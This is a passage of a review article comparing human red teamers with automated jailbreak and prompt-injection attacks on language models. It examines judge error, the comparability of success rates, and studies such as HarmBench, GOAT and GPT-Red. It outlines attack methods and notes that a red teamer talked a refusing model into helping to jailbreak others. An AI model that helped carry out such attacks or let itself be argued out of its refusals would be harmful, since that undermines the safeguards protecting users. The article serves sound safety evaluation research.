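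*ATTCK-R* (2026) similarly tested three candidate judges on 279 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of jailbreaks a judge detects with the share of its detections that are correct, were 86%, 66% and 62%. The best judge was good enough to be useful, but a poor one would also have misdirected the attack, as GPT-3.5 did when it replaced GPT-4 in TAP.

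*LatentBreak* (2025) found that its success rates varied little across three repetitions of the same experiments, and concluded that HarmBench's judge was a reliable choice. This shows that the judge is consistent, but a judge that made the same mistakes every time would also produce stable success rates. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, sensibly treats a judge's consistency and its disagreement with humans as separate measures.

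### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates how patients in general would fare. They say a comparison of success rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates are valid measurements of those quantities.

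A comparison of two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found a close equivalent in a published jailbreak study. It credited its own method with 89% and GCG with 31%, but its method had 392 chances per request and GCG had one. If a single try has a 1% chance of success and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 392 works is

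$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%.$$

They also asked Llama 2 each of the same plain questions 50 times. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the questions, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak. The comparison is only approximate because the judges were not identical.

Those questions also illustrate the second condition. Some were not harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of ten questions meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities clearly did so.

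Judge error can also make a comparison invalid. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, and the judge catches a share $t$ of the real successes but wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures. With one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two models each break 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 30% for the first model, its measured rate is 60%. If $t$ is 76% and $f$ is 16% for the second, its measured rate is 46%. The second model looks clearly safer, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

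In their GCG transfer test, Chao and colleagues measured a 57% success rate on GPT-3.5, which is above the highest expected rate under the formula. Their check of Llama Guard implies a $t$ of 53% and an $f$ of 7%, so the expected rate could not exceed 53% even if every attack worked. The check involved only about 50 real jailbreaks, so chance may explain the gap, but the judge's error rates may also have been different for GPT-3.5's replies.

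Conceptual coherence requires a comparison between people and algorithms to use the same harmful goals, the same access to the target and a comparable allowance of effort. Comparable effort is hard to define. Giving a person the same 90 messages as PAIR would test who uses each message better, but giving both the same budget would test who achieves more for the money, and the answer could easily be different. A person couldn't match GCG's roughly 256,000 model runs per request, but could try quite a few ideas in the 20 minutes that GCG needs on an A100. HarmBench's fixed templates don't correspond to any of these allowances.

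To measure success rates validly, researchers need to check the judge separately on replies to human attacks and replies to machine attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that gibberish suffixes may provoke confused replies that judges mistake for compliance, which would inflate GCG's success rate. PAIR and TAP use a judge to guide their search, so they could collect replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and their rates could be inflated too.

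They exempt red teaming that looks for examples instead of rates. If one of Anthropic's crowdworkers exposed a harm that nobody had listed, the conversation would be valuable even without a count of attempts, but it would not add to a success rate on a fixed list of behaviours.

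## Direct comparisons between human testers and automated attacks

HarmBench's human baseline was a fixed set of templates. In August 2024, a team led by researchers at the data company Scale AI, including people who had worked on the GCG and HarmBench papers, tested people working live instead. Several other comparisons followed, and their results disagree, partly because attackers improved and partly because the researchers counted human effort in very different ways.

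### Experienced testers against six algorithms

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red teamers a chat window and 240 of HarmBench's behaviours. Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading language models before release. Each had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another tester tried.

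The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B with different defences. RR disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model to stay safe even when that activity is disturbed, and DERTA trains it to stop and refuse partway through a harmful reply. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings, including GCG, PAIR and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN. The pooled rate below counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six attacks broke it.

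| Defence | People | Six algorithms pooled | Best single algorithm | Mean time per human success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) | 12.6 minutes |

Human testers beat the pooled algorithms by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. They also broke 70.4% of behaviours on a fourth defence, CYGNET, in 16.5 minutes on average. CYGNET's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues did not run the algorithms on it themselves.

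The main confound is that people could hold a conversation, while every algorithm had to succeed with one message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks needed more than one turn. If the other 8% were spread evenly across the defences, people broke about 4% of behaviours on RR, 6% on LAT and 7% on DERTA with a single message, less than the pooled algorithms did on each defence. These estimates probably understate what people could do in one message, since nobody asked them to try. The study therefore can't separate human skill from the advantage of a conversation.

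The choice of defences probably also favoured the human testers. Developers had already tested defences like these against automated attacks and reported single-digit attack success rates. A defence that failed those tests would have attracted less attention, but defences were not similarly selected for resisting human attacks. On the other hand, GCG and AutoPrompt could use the model's weights, which the human testers never saw.

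Judge error is unlikely to explain the human lead. Li and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, separately on machine and human attacks. On machine attacks it missed no real jailbreaks in their sample but accepted too many false ones, so people reviewed everything it flagged. On human attacks it rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, and Li and colleagues threw those out.

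The mean times leave out failures. On RR, if every failure took the full 30 minutes, testers spent about 42 minutes per success, before counting repeat attempts and review. Li and colleagues describe human red teaming as orders of magnitude more costly than the algorithms and say that a comparison at equal cost could come out differently. They explicitly decline to conclude that human red teaming is superior.

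Their results are perhaps more useful as a warning about relying on automated scores. The pooled algorithms broke LAT about as often as RR, but people broke LAT far more often. People also adapted to each defence. When a tactic that had worked well on CYGNET proved nearly useless on LAT, one tester came up with another that worked.

Expertise in the subject may matter too. Li and colleagues separately tested a model whose training was meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Across 43 questions, the human testers' success rate at recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the pooled algorithms, but their testing took 240 hours. None of the testers had technical experience in biosecurity, which Li and colleagues suspect held them back.

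### Attackers that hold a conversation

In October 2024, *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, a paper by researchers at Meta, presented an automated attacker that could also use several turns. GOAT is a general-purpose language model given instructions for seven known attack techniques. Before each message, it reasons about the target's last reply and which technique to use next. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, GOAT succeeded within ten attempts on 97% of requests against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. A later version of the paper gives 94% for GPT-4o.

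These rates measure only the automated attacker, so they don't show whether it performs as well as a human tester. The researchers wanted automation to cover known risks at scale so that human testers could explore new ones.

Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, also at Scale AI, did compare automated attackers with people in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025). They repeated Li and colleagues' human procedure on GPT-4o and had language models attack the same target. Commercial models often refuse to help with jailbreaking, so an experienced red teamer first persuaded one to cooperate, and the researchers reused that conversation to prepare other models. Each attacker then worked through nine human-written strategies, with up to ten tries at each, learning from its failures.

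On GPT-4o, people succeeded on 98% of behaviours, the best language-model attacker on 93% and the best other algorithm on 88.7%. The 93% attacker is Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the paper's abstract but Gemini 1.5 Pro in its results, where Sonnet is at 91%. All three success rates are high, so GPT-4o was an easy target by this measure and the comparison can't show much about differences in skill.

The language-model attackers did much worse on harder targets. The Gemini attacker succeeded on 32.5% of behaviours against RR, compared with 51.7% for people in the earlier study. It succeeded on 24% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites Kritz and colleagues for the claim that the most capable model attackers "perform on par with experienced human red-teamers". This claim is roughly right for GPT-4o but not for RR.

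However, another algorithm, Cascade, did better than people on RR. Kritz and colleagues cite a success rate of 83.3% for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that score well, and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench behaviours against the same type of defence.

| Attack on RR or the same type of defence | Success rate | Reported by |
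| --- | --- | --- |
| Six algorithms pooled | 8.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Language-model attacker | 32.5% | Kritz and colleagues |
| Experienced people | 51.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Cascade | 83.3% | Kritz and colleagues |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | Nasr and colleagues |

These studies used different judges and somewhat different sets of behaviours, so small gaps in the table mean little. The overall range is too wide for these differences to explain fully. Human testers' large lead on RR was over older algorithms at their default settings, and it did not last.

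The winning attacker also had information that the human testers lacked. Nasr and colleagues gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and its score depended partly on the target's token probabilities. People with the same information and more than 30 minutes might well have beaten 51.7%.

### Hackers who chose their own method

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied people who could choose whether to automate their attacks. They work for Dreadnode, a security firm that runs Crucible, a public platform where users attack language models to solve challenges, such as extracting protected information. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. When users automated at least some of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

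It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to automation. People who can write an attack script probably know more about security than the average user and may be willing to spend longer on a challenge, both of which would also help them when working by hand. Many users were casual. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41% never solved a challenge.

Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using automation. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to help with less obvious cases. Under the initial rules, the manual group includes both users who gave up after three messages and users who solved an easy challenge in three, so the net effect on the manual success rate is unclear.

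In more than half of the "automated" cases, the user also had manual sessions on the same challenge. These mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for purely automated cases. Users who solved a challenge by hand had no reason to start automating, so the mixed group probably contains many people who had already struggled. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that human involvement reduced success.

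Even in the purely automated cases, a person chose the challenge and set up the code, so the comparison is closer to one between testers with and without tools than to one between machines and people. Users who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people develop the strategy and programs search thoroughly, though a security firm may have a commercial interest in promoting automation.

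### A crowd against a search program

The next comparison is about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text a model will read, such as an email or web page, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. The goal differs from a jailbreak's, but the attacker still has to find words that get past the model's training.

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared the participants with an automated search on 29 scenarios. A language model proposed attacks and revised the more promising ones based on feedback about the target's responses. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries on each.

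This comparison is between a crowd and a single run of one program. Most individual submissions failed, and fewer than 3% succeeded on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

Nasr and colleagues think that the search would also benefit a lot from repeated runs, because its results varied considerably from one run to the next. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success in each scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in

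$$1 - 0.31^3 \approx 97\%$$

of them. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the runs, like GCG's suffixes, would tend to fail on the same cases.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, which beat the other two people. The comparison is rough because participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. It suggests that the automated search was about as good as a strong individual, and that the crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety.

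Nasr and colleagues conclude fairly strongly in favour of human attackers, based partly on the history of the field. Simple algorithms fool image classifiers far more effectively than any person could, and researchers expected the same methods to work on language models. Nasr and colleagues argue that attacking a language model is more like ordinary computer security, where attackers use automated tools but people devise most of the best new attacks. Their own results only partly support this, since their automated attacks broke most of the 12 defences they tested more than 90% of the time.

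By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a fully automated attack defeated an Anthropic defence that human red teamers had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours of testing.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger advantage for automation. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and the attacker had to find others. OpenAI used roughly as much computation for this as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

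Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

An ordinary GPT-5.5 model roughly matched people when it had to write one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red, which could also do this, did better still. So some of GPT-Red's lead over people came from testing and revising attacks, and some came from its special training.

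The 13% figure is far below the 100% that people achieved in Nasr and colleagues' competition, but much of the difference may come from how successes were counted. OpenAI describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average success rates. If 13% is an average over individual human attacks, the share of scenarios that at least one person broke could be far higher. PAIR's comparison with public templates had the same problem.

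GPT-Red may have had another advantage, because the range of earlier OpenAI models it trained against may have included GPT-5.1, although the scenarios were new to it. OpenAI was also testing its own attacker on its own model, and people had designed the scenarios and chosen the attackers' goals. The result may not carry over to jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues reran the competition's human-written attacks on the new model, none worked, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. This is good evidence that training against machine-written attacks can protect a model from known human ones, but weak evidence of how the model would hold up against people working live, who would see the old attacks fail and try something else.

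### Whether automation finds new kinds of attack

In one sense, automated methods have found new attacks since GCG. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that people often miss the unnatural but effective inputs that white-box methods discover, and it is hard to imagine a person writing one of GCG's gibberish suffixes. It is less clear whether automation can devise new strategies that a person would recognise as ideas.

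Nasr and colleagues found that the attacks their search produced varied widely in format, language and disguise, but "at a glance" they did not notice a completely new strategy that was missing from the literature or the internet. OpenAI's earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* similarly says that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work.

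Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, describe GPT-Red's attacks as novel. Their main example is a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. An early version of the system discovered it. In a footnote, they say that the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, but that another research group discovered it at about the same time. The example suggests that a machine can find a new attack without copying it from people, but it doesn't suggest that people couldn't have found it themselves.

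The two papers may both be right, because their systems worked differently. Nasr and colleagues' search used a general-purpose model that did not change during the search, so it had little to draw on beyond familiar strategies and the feedback it received. GPT-Red changed throughout a very long training run, and the new class of attack appeared only in the later stages. The number of defenders also mattered. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow set of strategies, and adding more defenders made its attacks more varied.

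Both assessments of novelty are informal, and one comes from the company that built the system. Wallace and colleagues also caution that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Their comparison could not test the ability to find new scenarios, because it used the competition's fixed list.
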